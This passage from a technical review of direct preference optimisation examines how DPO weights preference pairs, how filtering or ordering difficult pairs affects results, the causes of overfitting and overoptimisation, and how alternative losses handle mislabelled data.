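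The pair weight explains little of this order. It falls only from 0.5 to 0.40 by the time u reaches 0.4, and in the isolated-pair equation this decline lengthens the time to that point by 11% compared with a constant weight of 0.5. The test pairs also had no weight of their own, because they were never used in an update. A late learned step therefore means that training on other pairs carried over to the test pair slowly or unreliably.

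Measuring learned steps requires evaluating the model after every update, which takes a lot of compute for a whole dataset. Gao and colleagues therefore used *validation loss* instead. They split the data in half, trained a model on each half, and computed its DPO loss on the pairs in the other half. They repeated this three times with different splits and averaged the results. For the four models, the correlation between average learned step and average validation loss ranged from 0.92 to 0.93. A high correlation was likely from the start, because both measures depend on how much a pair's margin grows when the model trains on other data.

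Simpler measures did not work as well as validation loss. Pairs with high validation loss tended to have longer responses and lower reward-model scores for the chosen response relative to the rejected one, but the distributions for easy and difficult pairs overlapped heavily. Difficulty also depends partly on the model. Sorting the data by a 3-billion-parameter model's validation losses helped a 7-billion-parameter model, but less than sorting by the 7-billion-parameter model's own losses.

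### Does training on difficult pairs do harm?

Gao and colleagues then compared training on all the pairs in random order, all the pairs sorted from low to high validation loss, and only the easiest pairs, shuffled. For the last condition, they kept the easiest half of UltraFeedback and the easiest 60% of a smaller dataset of about 7,000 pairs from the company Argilla. They trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters for one pass over the data, with β at 0.01. They then used the reward model ArmoRM to compare the models' answers to the AlpacaEval 2 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo.

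In the sorted runs, win rates rose while the models trained on easy pairs and fell when they moved on to difficult ones. On UltraFeedback, the difficult pairs lowered the overall win rate by 9.4%. Training on the easy pairs in random order worked about as well as training on them in sorted order, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the difficult pairs. If anything, the learning rate favoured the baseline, because the researchers tuned it for random order and reused it for the other runs.

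Three further tests, all with Mistral 7B on the Argilla data, looked for other causes of the decline:

- Swapping the labels of the most difficult 40% of pairs did not prevent it.
- Mixing randomly chosen pairs into every batch, so that the model never saw only difficult ones, did not help.
- Raising or lowering the learning rate neither prevented the decline nor delayed it.

The label test is the least conclusive. Swapping all the labels in a group would help only if most were wrong. If a fifth were wrong, the swap would correct those and corrupt the rest. Gao and colleagues print the three Argilla pairs with the highest validation loss and describe two of them as mislabelled. In one, the prompt is a request to add punctuation to a phrase. The rejected response does so, while the chosen one adds a long travel description. Swapping only the labels that conflicted with ArmoRM's scores raised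 the length-controlled win rate on UltraFeedback from 15.1% to 15.4% for Mistral 7B and from 18.2% to 19.1% for Llama 3 8B. Label errors therefore explain some of the difficulty, but probably not most of the harm.

The printed examples also suggest that the most difficult pairs conflict with the easy ones. In the easiest pairs, the rejected responses are full of giggling and childish exclamations. One of the three most difficult pairs has a chosen response in much the same style. A model that has learned from the easy pairs to avoid that style gives this difficult pair a negative margin, so DPO gives the pair a weight above one half.

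A pair with loss ℓ has a relative weight of 1 − e^(−ℓ). A loss of 0.3 gives a weight of 0.26, and a loss of 1 gives 0.63. Weight rises with loss, so ranking pairs by their loss under one model also ranks them by the weight DPO would give them under that model. Removing the pairs with the highest validation loss therefore removes roughly the pairs that DPO would emphasise late in training.

The results are evidence that this emphasis on difficult pairs is not always useful, but they do not show that the emphasis causes the harm. With β at 0.01, a pair with a margin of −40 has only 1.5 times the weight of a pair with a margin of +40. Unless the margins were much further from zero, the difficult pairs were harmful even at close to ordinary weight.

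### Larger models and the cost of filtering

Gao and colleagues argue that difficult pairs exceed the model's capacity. To test this, they trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes on the Argilla data, sorted by validation loss, with ten runs per size. They fitted a parabola to the win rates at different points in training and took its peak as the best share of the data to use. This share was 64% for the model with 3 billion parameters, 71% for the one with 7 billion and 81% for the one with 14 billion.

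The trend supports their explanation, but the evidence is limited to three model sizes from one family and one small dataset. The exact peaks also depend on the choice to fit a parabola. Pairs near the point where performance began to fall often involved arithmetic or languages such as Japanese and Filipino, so larger models may cope better because they start with more knowledge of mathematics or languages, rather than because they have more capacity to learn preferences.

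This work led to *Selective DPO*, which trains on the easiest half of the pairs in order of validation loss. On UltraFeedback, Mistral 7B reached a length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 27.1% with Selective DPO, compared with 15.1% with ordinary DPO, and Llama 3 8B reached 24.9%, compared with 18.2%. Selective DPO also encouraged longer responses, which Gao and colleagues list as a limitation.

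Filtering out difficult pairs can remove useful skills, even when it improves a model by another measure of quality. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Mistral 7B scored 30.4% after ordinary DPO but 14.5% after Selective DPO, which kept the easiest half of the pairs. Keeping the easiest 60% brought the score back to 28.6%. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the loss of mathematical pairs and partly to answers in the wrong format. Gemma 2 9B was almost unaffected.

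### Difficult pairs under supervised training

Difficult pairs that one preference loss uses poorly might still be useful with another. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define difficulty by the quality ratings that come with many preference datasets. A pair is more difficult when the ratings of its chosen and rejected responses are closer. They first trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs from each of three difficulty levels. Pairs with wide gaps gave the highest win rates, and the loss on them fell fastest.

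*MixDPO* sorts the pairs from wide to narrow gaps and trains on them with DPO until the gap drops below 0.5. It then switches to SFT on the chosen responses of the remaining 7,387 pairs, about 12% of the data. This avoids pushing down rejected responses that are similar to the chosen ones, which can cause likelihood displacement.

The table gives AlpacaEval 2 win rates for Llama 3 8B trained on UltraFeedback, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

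| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.73% | 10.19% |
| DPO | 9.37% | 16.77% |
| Selective DPO | 8.85% | 30.43% |
| MixDPO, SFT for gaps below 0.5 | 14.42% | 36.65% |
| MixDPO, SFT for gaps below 1 | 6.48% | 25.47% |
| MixDPO, SFT for gaps below 1.5 | 3.80% | 2.61% |

In a separate comparison of MixDPO's parts, DPO on sorted data did better than DPO on shuffled data. Finishing with SFT on the difficult pairs raised the length-controlled win rate more than discarding them did. However, with Llama 3 8B, MixDPO won only 16.6% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of demanding user questions, while DPO won 20.4%.

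The threshold results limit the conclusions we can draw about difficult pairs in general. SFT helped when it covered the most difficult eighth of the data, but it undid almost all the gains from DPO when it covered about half. After SFT on the chosen responses of the whole dataset, the model had a length-controlled win rate of 0.27%.

It is also unclear whether the difficult pairs were useful or whether any short SFT stage would have helped, for example by making the answers shorter. Pang and colleagues swapped the most difficult tenth of the pairs with the next most difficult tenth, so that DPO trained on the most difficult pairs and SFT on slightly easier ones. The length-controlled win rate fell to 8.72%. This suggests that the assignment of pairs to losses matters, but the test changed both stages at once. SFT on an equal number of easy pairs, with the DPO stage unchanged, would be a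 more direct test.

The table also shows that Selective DPO's raw win rate was far above DPO's, but its length-controlled win rate was slightly lower. The length-controlled rate also fell for Mistral 7B, from 5.14% to 3.91%. Gao and colleagues had found large length-controlled gains for both models, so these gains may depend on the judge or on training details.

### Keeping only the pairs with small gaps

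The opposite selection rule can also produce gains. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) kept only the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit-reward gap u. They computed the gap using a DPO-trained version of Llama 3 8B, with its SFT checkpoint as the reference. They then trained a different model, the Tülu 3 8B SFT model, on the selected pairs. The table gives its length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates.

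| Dataset | All pairs | Random 10% | Smallest-gap 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.84% | 16.58% | 17.92% |
| Skywork | 18.13% | 19.60% | 20.56% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.44% | 17.53% | 18.41% |
| RLHFlow | 18.74% | 18.57% | 19.85% |

The selected pairs beat a random tenth by 0.9 to 1.3 percentage points on each dataset. Much of the saving in data has little to do with difficulty, because even a random tenth came within 1.3 points of the full dataset and beat it on Skywork.

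The theoretical argument for the method is weaker than the results. Qi and colleagues state that the weight σ(−βΔ) is largest when the gap is zero, so the closest pairs give the strongest training signal. This is true only if negative gaps are excluded, because they get even larger weights. Their procedure includes negative gaps and ranks them first, so the top-ranked pairs are those where the scoring model most strongly contradicts the label. Some of those pairs may be close calls, but others may be errors.

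The gap also comes from the scoring model. A small gap may predict that a pair will saturate slowly, but the Tülu model still starts training with equal weights on all the selected pairs.

### Do the studies measure the same difficulty?

| Study | Difficult pairs have | Source of the measure | Treatment of difficult pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | High DPO loss when held out | Models trained on half of the same data | Leave them out |
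| Pang and colleagues | A small gap between quality ratings | Ratings in the dataset | Train on them last, with SFT |
| Qi and colleagues | A small or negative implicit-reward gap | A separate model, already trained with DPO | Train on them alone |

The studies disagree partly because they use different measures. A rating gap measures how clearly one response beats the other, while validation loss measures how well a model learns to predict the preference label. A pair of maths answers, one right and one wrong, can have a wide rating gap and still be difficult for a small model. Pang and colleagues found a clear correlation between rating gap and validation loss on UltraFeedback, but Gao and colleagues found too much overlap to use ratings as a substitute for validation loss. The choice of measure also affects training results. MixDPO's length-controlled win rate fell from 14.42% to 7.05%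 when it sorted pairs by a reward model's score gap instead of the dataset's ratings.

Rating gaps may also reflect both the difficulty of a pair and the quality of its data. Pairs with wide gaps often have higher-quality chosen responses, and Pan and colleagues found that higher-quality chosen responses improved the model far more than wider gaps did. Part of the apparent benefit of easy pairs in the MixDPO experiments could therefore come from the quality of their chosen responses.

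Leaving out difficult pairs and keeping only difficult pairs both seem to work, and differences in how difficulty was measured do not easily explain this. A high DPO loss and a small or negative implicit-reward gap are the same property, computed here by different models. One group used models that started from the same checkpoint as the model they were going to train, and the other used a model that had been trained differently. The order of difficulty was similar across models in the 40 runs, so the two rankings probably overlap, though none of these studies compared them.

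The amount of data is a more likely explanation. Gao and colleagues recommend keeping about half of UltraFeedback, and report that keeping too little also hurts, because only the simplest pairs remain. Qi and colleagues let every method keep only 10%. The method they attribute to Gao and colleagues scored 16.69% on UltraFeedback, below a random 10%, but they describe it as selecting by policy margin and reward-model uncertainty, which does not match Selective DPO. Their result is therefore compatible with the finding that the easiest half is better than the whole dataset. The starting model may matter too, since a model with broader SFT may learn from pairs that were too difficult for the others.

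A direct test would train one model on the easiest and the hardest pairs, at 10% and at 50% of the data, using rankings from both kinds of scoring model. It would need to measure mathematics as well as chat, given the losses on GSM8K.

### Ordering the whole dataset

Filtering and ordering are separate interventions, and the evidence for ordering is stronger when difficulty is measured in more than one way. In *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) score the difficulty of both the prompt and the response pair. They measure *prompt complexity* by sampling ten responses to a prompt and calculating the variation in their perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. *Pairwise distinguishability* is the difference between the scores GPT-4 gives the two responses. The two measures had a correlation of only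 0.12 on UltraFeedback.

They divided the data into a three-by-three grid and trained on one cell after another. The best fixed orders moved diagonally, from simple prompts with clear preferences to complex prompts with close ones. A *self-paced* version chose the next cell based on how much the model's validation loss on that cell had just fallen. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 win rates averaged over five seeds, with standard deviations of 0.6 to 0.9 points.

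| Order of training | UltraFeedback, Llama 3 8B | OpenAssistant, Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 28.6% | 24.2% |
| Stages with randomly assigned pairs | 27.8% | 23.2% |
| Stages by prompt complexity | 29.3% | 24.8% |
| Stages by distinguishability | 32.1% | 27.5% |
| Stages by both, best fixed order | 35.1% | 30.5% |
| Stages by both, self-paced | 35.6% | 30.8% |

The random-stage control shows that splitting training into stages gives no benefit by itself. The gain from sorting by distinguishability agrees with the MixDPO result, since both measures are gaps between quality scores. It is also compatible with the finding that shuffled easy pairs work as well as sorted ones, because that finding concerned order within the easier part of the data. The self-paced order was close to one of the fixed diagonal orders, and the small difference in win rates suggests that choosing cells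 during training adds little.

With all the pairs kept in training, the curriculum helped most on difficult prompts. Its advantage over ordinary DPO was 4.2 percentage points in the easiest cell of the test data and 12.8 in the most difficult. In a blind comparison on 300 prompts, human annotators preferred the curriculum-trained model's answers 58.3% of the time and ordinary DPO's 27.0% of the time.

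These curricula also change the reference model, so the results do not show what ordering would do in standard DPO. Whenever the estimated KL divergence exceeds 0.05, training replaces the reference model with the current policy. This resets every margin to zero and every relative weight to one half, so saturated pairs count fully again. It also lets the policy move further from its starting point than a fixed reference model would. According to Li and colleagues, all the curriculum methods in the comparison used this mechanism, so it cannot explain the differences between orders. But it may affect how much any order helps, and they did not report runs with a fixed reference model.

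Their explanation for the gains is also doubtful. They argue that pairs with similar responses have margins near zero, which makes the weights vary widely between 0 and 1 and adds noise to the gradient. But the formula gives nearly uniform weights when margins are near zero. Noise from these pairs would have to come mainly from the directions g, or from margins that are not actually near zero.

Croitoru, Hondru and colleagues (2026) increase the model's capacity as the training pairs get harder. In *Curriculum-DPO++*, they train image generators on pairs sorted by how far apart a reward model ranks the two images. They start with few trainable layers and small LoRA matrices, then train more layers and enlarge the matrices, because a model with too much capacity might overfit the easy pairs at the start. They report better results than with their earlier method, which ordered the data but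 kept the capacity fixed.

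## Does the weighting prevent overfitting?

The pair weight slows overfitting but cannot stop it. The weight shrinks for pairs that the model already fits, but it never reaches zero, so those pairs continue to affect training. It also depends only on the margins of the training pairs, so it carries no information about the many responses that appear in no pair.

Researchers use "overfitting" and "overoptimisation" for several problems that can occur separately.

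| Problem | How to detect it |
|---|---|
| Memorised pairs | The loss keeps falling on training pairs but rises on held-out pairs |
| Drift from the reference model | The KL divergence grows |
| Worse outputs | Judges or benchmarks rate the model's new answers lower |

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) equates overoptimisation in DPO with overfitting to the training set. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, distinguish the two. They attribute overoptimisation to data that do not cover every response the policy might write. The policy can then move towards responses whose quality cannot be judged from the data, even if it has memorised nothing.

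### The case for the weight as a regulariser

A regulariser is anything in training that discourages a model from fitting its data too closely. Saturation meets this definition because a pair with a large margin has little weight and little loss left to reduce.

This matters most when training passes over the data several times. In the first pass, a pair has a low weight only if training on other pairs has already raised its margin, so the model learns little new from it. From the second pass onwards, pairs that the model has memorised also get low weights.

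The same mechanism has a drawback because pairs that the model cannot predict from the rest of the data keep their weight, so training pushes the model most strongly to memorise unusual pairs. Some of these are the difficult pairs described in the previous section, which lowered win rates.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Preference Optimization Doing, How and Why?*, argue that the weight's main role is to reduce overfitting. They trained Pythia 2.8B on UltraFeedback with β at 0.1, then collected the finished model's answers to prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data. At every thousandth step of training, they calculated

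G = ∇( average of −log π(final answer | prompt) ) · ∇( DPO loss )

If G is positive, a small step that lowers the DPO loss also makes the final answers more probable. Wang and colleagues call G *gradient alignment*. It can also be calculated for one part of the loss at a time.

For the whole loss, G stayed positive throughout training. The push towards chosen responses and the push away from rejected ones had opposite effects for much of the run:

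- At first, raising the chosen responses moved the model towards its final answers, while lowering the rejected ones moved it away.
- Around step 3,500, lowering the rejected responses began to help.
- After about step 5,500, raising the chosen responses began to work against the final answers.

These turning points are approximate because they fall between measured checkpoints. It is also unclear how many passes over the data they correspond to. The usual version of UltraFeedback has about 61,000 pairs, so the stated two passes in batches of 32 would take only about 3,800 steps.

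Wang and colleagues suspected that the model had overfitted to the chosen responses. They repeated the measurement using the finished model's answers to training prompts, and the exchange of roles disappeared. Late in training, raising the probability of the chosen responses still supported the model's final answers to training prompts, but no longer supported its answers to new ones. The chosen term had the larger gradient throughout, so gradient size does not explain the change.

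To study the weight, they divided the pairs at each checkpoint into thirds, from highest to lowest weight. The top third did not consistently contribute most to the final answers, even though the weight itself multiplies the gradients. They conclude that the weight is unreliable as a reward signal and works instead as a regulariser, by shifting attention away from pairs that the model has learned. (At one point the paper describes well-learned pairs as having small margins, but its formula gives low weights to pairs with large margins.)

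The experiments do not test this conclusion directly. No DPO run removes or flattens the weight, and the only runs that drop a weighted third use PPO. Comparing the thirds shows which pairs move the model towards its final answers, but not whether it would have overfitted more with equal weights. The measure also does not show whether those answers are good.

The researchers also left out batches with unusually large gradients, and including them changed the DPO results noticeably. They left these batches out to imitate gradient clipping, but clipping shrinks a large gradient and still uses it.

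In some DPO runs, Wang and colleagues changed the balance between the chosen and rejected responses. Removing the rejected term for the first 3,000 steps, or the chosen term after step 6,000, lowered win rates or made training unstable. A term can therefore be useful even when it works against the final answers.

They then tested *controlled DPO*, which multiplies the chosen log-ratio by 1 − λ and the rejected log-ratio by λ, and raises λ from 0 to 1 during training. The table gives win rates against the SFT model, averaged over five seeds.

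| Model | DPO | Controlled DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 76.7% | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 72.1% | 87.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 67.7% | 69.5% |

These gains are consistent with the exchange of roles, but they don't isolate the effect of the pair weight. λ is inside the sigmoid, so changing it changes both the weight and the direction of the update. Controlled DPO also has two extra settings, the steps at which λ starts and stops rising, and the table uses the best settings found for each method. In several runs, performance fell once the rejected term dominated.

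### Why the best margin is infinite

The weight may not prevent overfitting, because the loss −log σ(βΔ) keeps falling as the margin Δ grows. A pair with a single label therefore has no best finite margin, and a model flexible enough to fit each pair separately can always lower its loss by widening the margins.

Repeated votes change this when annotators disagree. If eight of ten annotators prefer the same response, the ideal margin is log(4)/β, or 13.9 nats with β at 0.1. At that margin, the eight majority labels act to increase the margin with a total relative weight of 8 × 0.2 = 1.6, and the two minority labels act to reduce it with 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, so it stops growing. Saturation determines the margin at which the two sides balance, but without the two dissenting votes the margin would keep growing.

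In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) prove the single-label version for a simplified policy with one free parameter per response. If no response appears in more than one pair, every global minimum of the DPO loss has infinite margins, for every β above zero. They conclude that β can limit how fast training approaches this solution but cannot change the solution itself.

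In a real language model, related pairs partly replace repeated votes. If two similar prompts have conflicting labels, a model that treats them alike is pushed in opposite directions, as in the example with ten annotators. Fisch and colleagues reply that a model with billions of parameters has far more freedom than a preference dataset can constrain. Both points are reasonable, and which matters more depends on how long training lasts, because the model has little chance to fit pairs separately in a single pass but more over many passes.

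The speed at which the margin grows also matters, because no training run reaches an infinite margin. For an isolated pair under plain gradient steps, each doubling of the training time eventually adds 7 nats to the margin at β = 0.1, but only 1.4 nats at β = 0.5. A larger β is therefore a safeguard in a run of fixed length, and Dutulescu and colleagues found that a very small β can be ruinous in practice. But β does not set a maximum distance from the reference model. Even the finite margin in Kruzhilov's stopping rule comes from a tolerance that depends on the learning rate and the rest of the training setup.

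AdamW further weakens the pair weight's protection against overfitting, because its steps do not shrink in proportion to the gradient. When all the pairs saturate together, the learning-rate schedule therefore does more than the pair weight to end training.

### Losses with a finite target

Azar and colleagues made an earlier version of the argument in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2023). If everyone prefers one response, the Bradley–Terry model requires an infinite reward gap. The optimal policy then gives the other response zero probability, however large β is. Their alternative, *identity preference optimisation* (IPO), uses a squared loss:

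( Δ − 1/(2β) )²

The target margin is 1/(2β), or 5 nats when β is 0.1. Differentiating the loss gives a pair weight of 1/β − 2Δ, where Δ is the current margin. The weight is 10 at the start, 4 at a margin of 3 and zero at a margin of 5. At a margin of 8 it is −6, so the pair pushes the margin back down. DPO's weight is always positive, so a pair never pushes its own margin down.

The table compares the margins that minimise each loss when β is 0.1.

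| Votes for the chosen response | Best margin under DPO | Best margin under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| 9 of 10 | 22.0 | 4.0 |
| 99 of 100 | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| All | Infinite | 5.0 |

Under DPO, the best margin depends on the logarithm of the odds, so the last few votes change it greatly as the vote nears unanimity. Under IPO, the best margin rises in proportion to the share of votes. The two columns don't show which method is more conservative in practice, because developers can choose a different β for each.

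Fisch and colleagues also set finite targets, which they take from a separate reward model. They train this model first, then train the policy so that the difference between its implicit rewards for the two responses in a pair matches the difference between the reward model's scores. The loss is again a squared error, but each pair has its own target. The method needs the separate reward model that DPO was designed to avoid, although the scores need to be computed only once, before policy training begins.

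The method also has a pessimistic version, which considers a family of plausible reward models and optimises for the worst case, because any one reward model may be wrong. In practice, this adds a KL penalty to the loss. The distilled policies performed about as well as DPO and IPO on unbiased preference data and better on deliberately biased data, especially in the pessimistic version.

### A small loss can hide a large shift in probability

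A finite target limits the margin but doesn't fix either response's probability, so likelihood displacement can still occur. *Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline* (2024) reports displacement in DPO runs where the margin and the share of pairs with correctly ordered rewards both improved.

Fisch and colleagues show that, in a simplified setting, a policy reaches the minimum loss as long as it gives the rejected responses zero probability and the chosen ones any probability above zero. It can therefore give almost all its probability to responses that appear nowhere in the data.

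Suppose the reference model gives the chosen and rejected responses a probability of 0.3 each, and all other responses a combined 0.4. One trained policy gives the chosen response 0.6, and another gives it 0.001. If both make the chosen response e^100 times as likely as the rejected one, both have a margin of 100. With β at 0.1, they have the same loss of 0.000045 and the same pair weight. But the first policy usually writes the chosen response, while the second writes something else 99.9% of the time.

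DPO is derived from an objective with a KL penalty, which averages over the policy's own outputs. The DPO loss has no separate KL term and is computed only on the responses in the dataset. A policy can therefore fit every training pair closely while moving far from the reference model on other responses.

Huang and colleagues construct a small case in which this does harm. It has one prompt, four possible answers, and n preference pairs drawn from the reference model. The model can represent only two reward functions. Both give the safe answer a reward of 0.5 and the common bad answer 0. One function gives the first rare answer a reward of 1 and the second 0, and the other function swaps these two rewards.

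With n = 10, the dataset has about a 12% chance of containing neither rare answer. In that case, both reward functions fit the data equally well. The table assumes that training picks the wrong one, with β at 0.1.

| Answer | True reward | Reference probability | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.72 |
| Best, rare | 1 | 0.05 | 0.00004 | 0.002 |
| Bad, rare | 0 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.26 |
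| Bad, common | 0 | 0.40 | 0.0003 | 0.02 |
| Average true reward | | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.36 |

The only informative comparisons in the data are between the safe answer and the common bad one. DPO correctly learns to prefer the safe answer of the two, with a margin of 5 nats, but assigns most of the probability to a bad answer that does not appear in the training data. Both answers in the data become less likely. The KL divergence from the reference model is 2.6 nats.

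A different policy could have the same margin and loss while leaving both rare answers at 0.05. Its KL divergence would be only 0.5 nats and its average reward about 0.50. The pair weight is the same for both policies, so it cannot move training towards the better one.

A larger β helps when DPO picks the wrong reward function but hurts when it picks the right one. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 increases DPO's average reward from 0.03 to 0.33 in the first case and reduces it from 0.97 to 0.48 in the second. Huang and colleagues call this the trade-off between bias and overoptimisation.

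*χ²-preference optimisation* (χPO) changes how the loss measures movement away from the reference model. Let z be the ratio of a response's policy probability to its reference probability. DPO uses log z, while χPO uses z + log z. For a response that has become 20 times as likely, the value is 3 under DPO and 23 under χPO. For one that has become 20 times less likely, the values are nearly equal, at −3.0 and −2.9. Under χPO, a smaller rise in a response's probability is therefore enough to account for a given reward, so training pushes the policy less towards concentrating on any one answer.

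If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, the optimal policy under the usual KL penalty can make a response up to about 22,000 times as likely as before. Under χPO's penalty, it can make a response at most about 11 times as likely. χPO also clips the reward difference inside the sigmoid, so a pair's gradient is zero once its difference exceeds the clipping threshold. This never happens in DPO.

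The main theorem guarantees that χPO performs nearly as well as any policy whose responses the data cover well. DPO's guarantee requires the data to cover every policy the model could learn, including bad ones. The χPO guarantee assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, responses drawn from the reference model and a model class that contains the ideal policy.

The worked example proves that a KL-based method can fail, but it does not measure how often it does. The failure requires an unlucky sample, a model limited to two reward functions and a tie broken in the worst possible way. The calculation also applies only when β is at most 1/(2 log n), which is 0.22 here. Huang and colleagues give a more complicated construction that covers every β.

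### What happens in long training runs

In practice, a model can memorise its training pairs without writing worse answers. In *Zephyr* (2023), Tunstall and colleagues found that their 7-billion-parameter model ordered almost all of its training pairs correctly after one pass of DPO. Further training did not harm its scores on chat benchmarks, and their best model had completed three passes.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) that answer quality first rose and then fell as policies moved further from the reference model. The decline often began during the first pass through the data, before the model had seen any pair twice, so repeated exposure cannot explain it. Drift towards responses that the data cover poorly is a better explanation, and it agrees with the χPO example.

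In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) trained models of 7 to 34 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and compared each checkpoint with the starting model on AlpacaEval 2 prompts. For every model, DPO's win rate rose during the first few passes through the data and then dropped substantially.

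Held-out loss was a poor predictor of when this would happen. The checkpoint with the lowest held-out DPO loss did not have the highest win rate, and win rates tended to be higher when the loss was higher.

One possible reason is that a few badly ordered pairs can dominate the average loss. Suppose nine held-out pairs in ten have a margin of +20 and the tenth has −20, with β at 0.1. The average loss is 0.33. If further training doubles every margin, the loss rises to 0.42, although the model still orders the same nine pairs correctly. The held-out loss may therefore rise because the model has become more confident, even if its preferences have not become worse.

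Barla and colleagues go too far in concluding that early stopping cannot solve the problem because developers cannot monitor answer quality during training. Developers can generate and judge answers at each checkpoint, which is expensive but is how the researchers found the decline. Their results are better evidence against stopping at the lowest DPO loss than against early stopping in general.

*Pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimisation* (PEPO) splits the preference pairs into separate parts and trains a small LoRA adapter on each, using a slightly modified DPO loss. To generate an answer, it takes the lowest probability that any adapter assigns to each candidate and rescales the results. An answer therefore becomes likely only if all the adapters give it a relatively high probability, so an adapter that favours a response because of an accident in its share of the data can't make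 that response likely by itself.

With two adapters for the 7-billion-parameter models and three for Llama, PEPO's win rates rose and then levelled off. The table compares PEPO with χPO and with DPO plus an SFT term, using each method's best checkpoint.

| Model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with SFT term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

UltraFeedback is a difficult test for χPO because other models wrote its responses, while χPO's guarantee assumes that the reference model wrote them. PEPO's guarantee drops that assumption, but it covers only problems with a finite list of prompts and responses, where the probability of each response to each prompt is a separate parameter, so it does not extend to neural networks.

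The win rates may also be stable because each adapter gets less training than the single DPO model over the same number of passes. With three adapters, each trains on a third of the data and makes a third as many updates per pass. Comparing the methods at equal numbers of updates would show how much of the stability comes from combining the adapters. Using more adapters also lowered performance for Zephyr and Mistral, since each adapter then had less data to learn from.

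Models can also lose skills in areas that the preference data do not cover. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* describes models that learned commonsense reasoning and mathematics during SFT and were then trained on Anthropic's preference data. Both DPO and IPO significantly lowered their scores on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, and on two sets of mathematics problems. IPO's finite target did not prevent this. The paper attributes the declines to a lack of effective KL regularisation, and reports that adding an explicit penalty for moving away from the reference model reduced them.

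Limiting how the parameters can change may also help prevent overfitting. *Orthogonal Finetuning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that DPO models tend to write overly long answers with little variety, which it attributes to overfitting on the rejected responses. Its method restricts training to rotating and stretching the model's existing weight vectors. Compared with DPO, this raised a diversity score by 6 points on average and AlpacaEval 2 scores by up to 2.8 points.

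## What happens to mislabelled pairs under different losses?

A preference pair with the wrong label can gain weight during DPO training. If the model learns the right preference from other pairs, the mislabelled pair's margin Δ becomes negative and its relative weight σ(−βΔ) rises towards 1. Some alternative losses reduce the weight of pairs that look mislabelled, but also of correctly labelled pairs that are difficult for the model.

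*ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites studies that found between 20% and 40% of preference labels to be wrong or ambiguous, whether the annotators were people or language models.

### When does a wrong label gain weight?

Suppose a dataset contains the Canberra pair with its labels swapped, so that the Sydney sentence is the chosen response. Training on other questions about capitals raises the log-probability of the Canberra sentence by 30 nats relative to the Sydney one. With β at 0.1, the swapped pair then has a margin of −30 and a relative weight of 0.953. A correctly labelled copy would have a margin of +30 and a relative weight of 0.047, so the mislabelled pair has about 20 times the weight of the correct one.

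A mislabelled pair gets a large weight only if the model learns the right answer from other pairs. Otherwise, its margin stays near zero and its weight stays ordinary. Over many passes through the data, the model may also memorise the swapped pair. As it learns the error, the pair's margin becomes positive and its weight falls. Systematic errors can reverse the pattern. If annotators usually prefer the longer answer even when it is worse, the model learns that rule, and the correctly labelled exceptions get the large weights.

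The results of Liang and colleagues are consistent with memorisation. They trained Mistral 7B with DPO on Reddit summaries after swapping 20% of the labels. The model's win rate against the reference summaries fell from 56.8% after one pass to 48.6% after three. In DPO runs with Llama 2 7B, the losses of swapped and correct pairs also became more alike as training continued.

Random errors also shrink the ideal margin. Suppose that a share α of raters prefer one response, and that chance then swaps a share ε of the labels. The share of labels in favour of that response becomes

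q = (1 − ε)α + ε(1 − α)

*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) shows that label noise moves the ideal value of βΔ from log(α/(1 − α)) to log(q/(1 − q)). With α = 0.95, ε = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the ideal margin falls from 29.4 to 18.2 nats. Random errors shrink the margin but don't change its sign as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong.

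### Weights under other margin losses

Many preference losses are functions f(u) of the scaled margin u = βΔ. By the chain rule, a pair's weight under such a loss is −βf′(u). Where the loss rises with the margin, the weight is negative and training on the pair lowers its margin. For DPO, f(u) is log(1 + e^(−u)), so the weight is βσ(−βΔ).

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) collects losses of this form from earlier research on classification. The table shows the pair weights for four of them, with β = 0.1.

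| Loss | f(u) | Weight at Δ = −40 | Weight at Δ = 0 | Weight at Δ = +40 | Weight at −40 divided by weight at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + e^(−u)) | 0.098 | 0.050 | 0.0018 | 2.0 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − u) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Exponential | e^(−u) | 5.5 | 0.10 | 0.0018 | 55 |
| Savage | 1/(1 + e^u)² | 0.0035 | 0.025 | 0.000064 | 0.14 |

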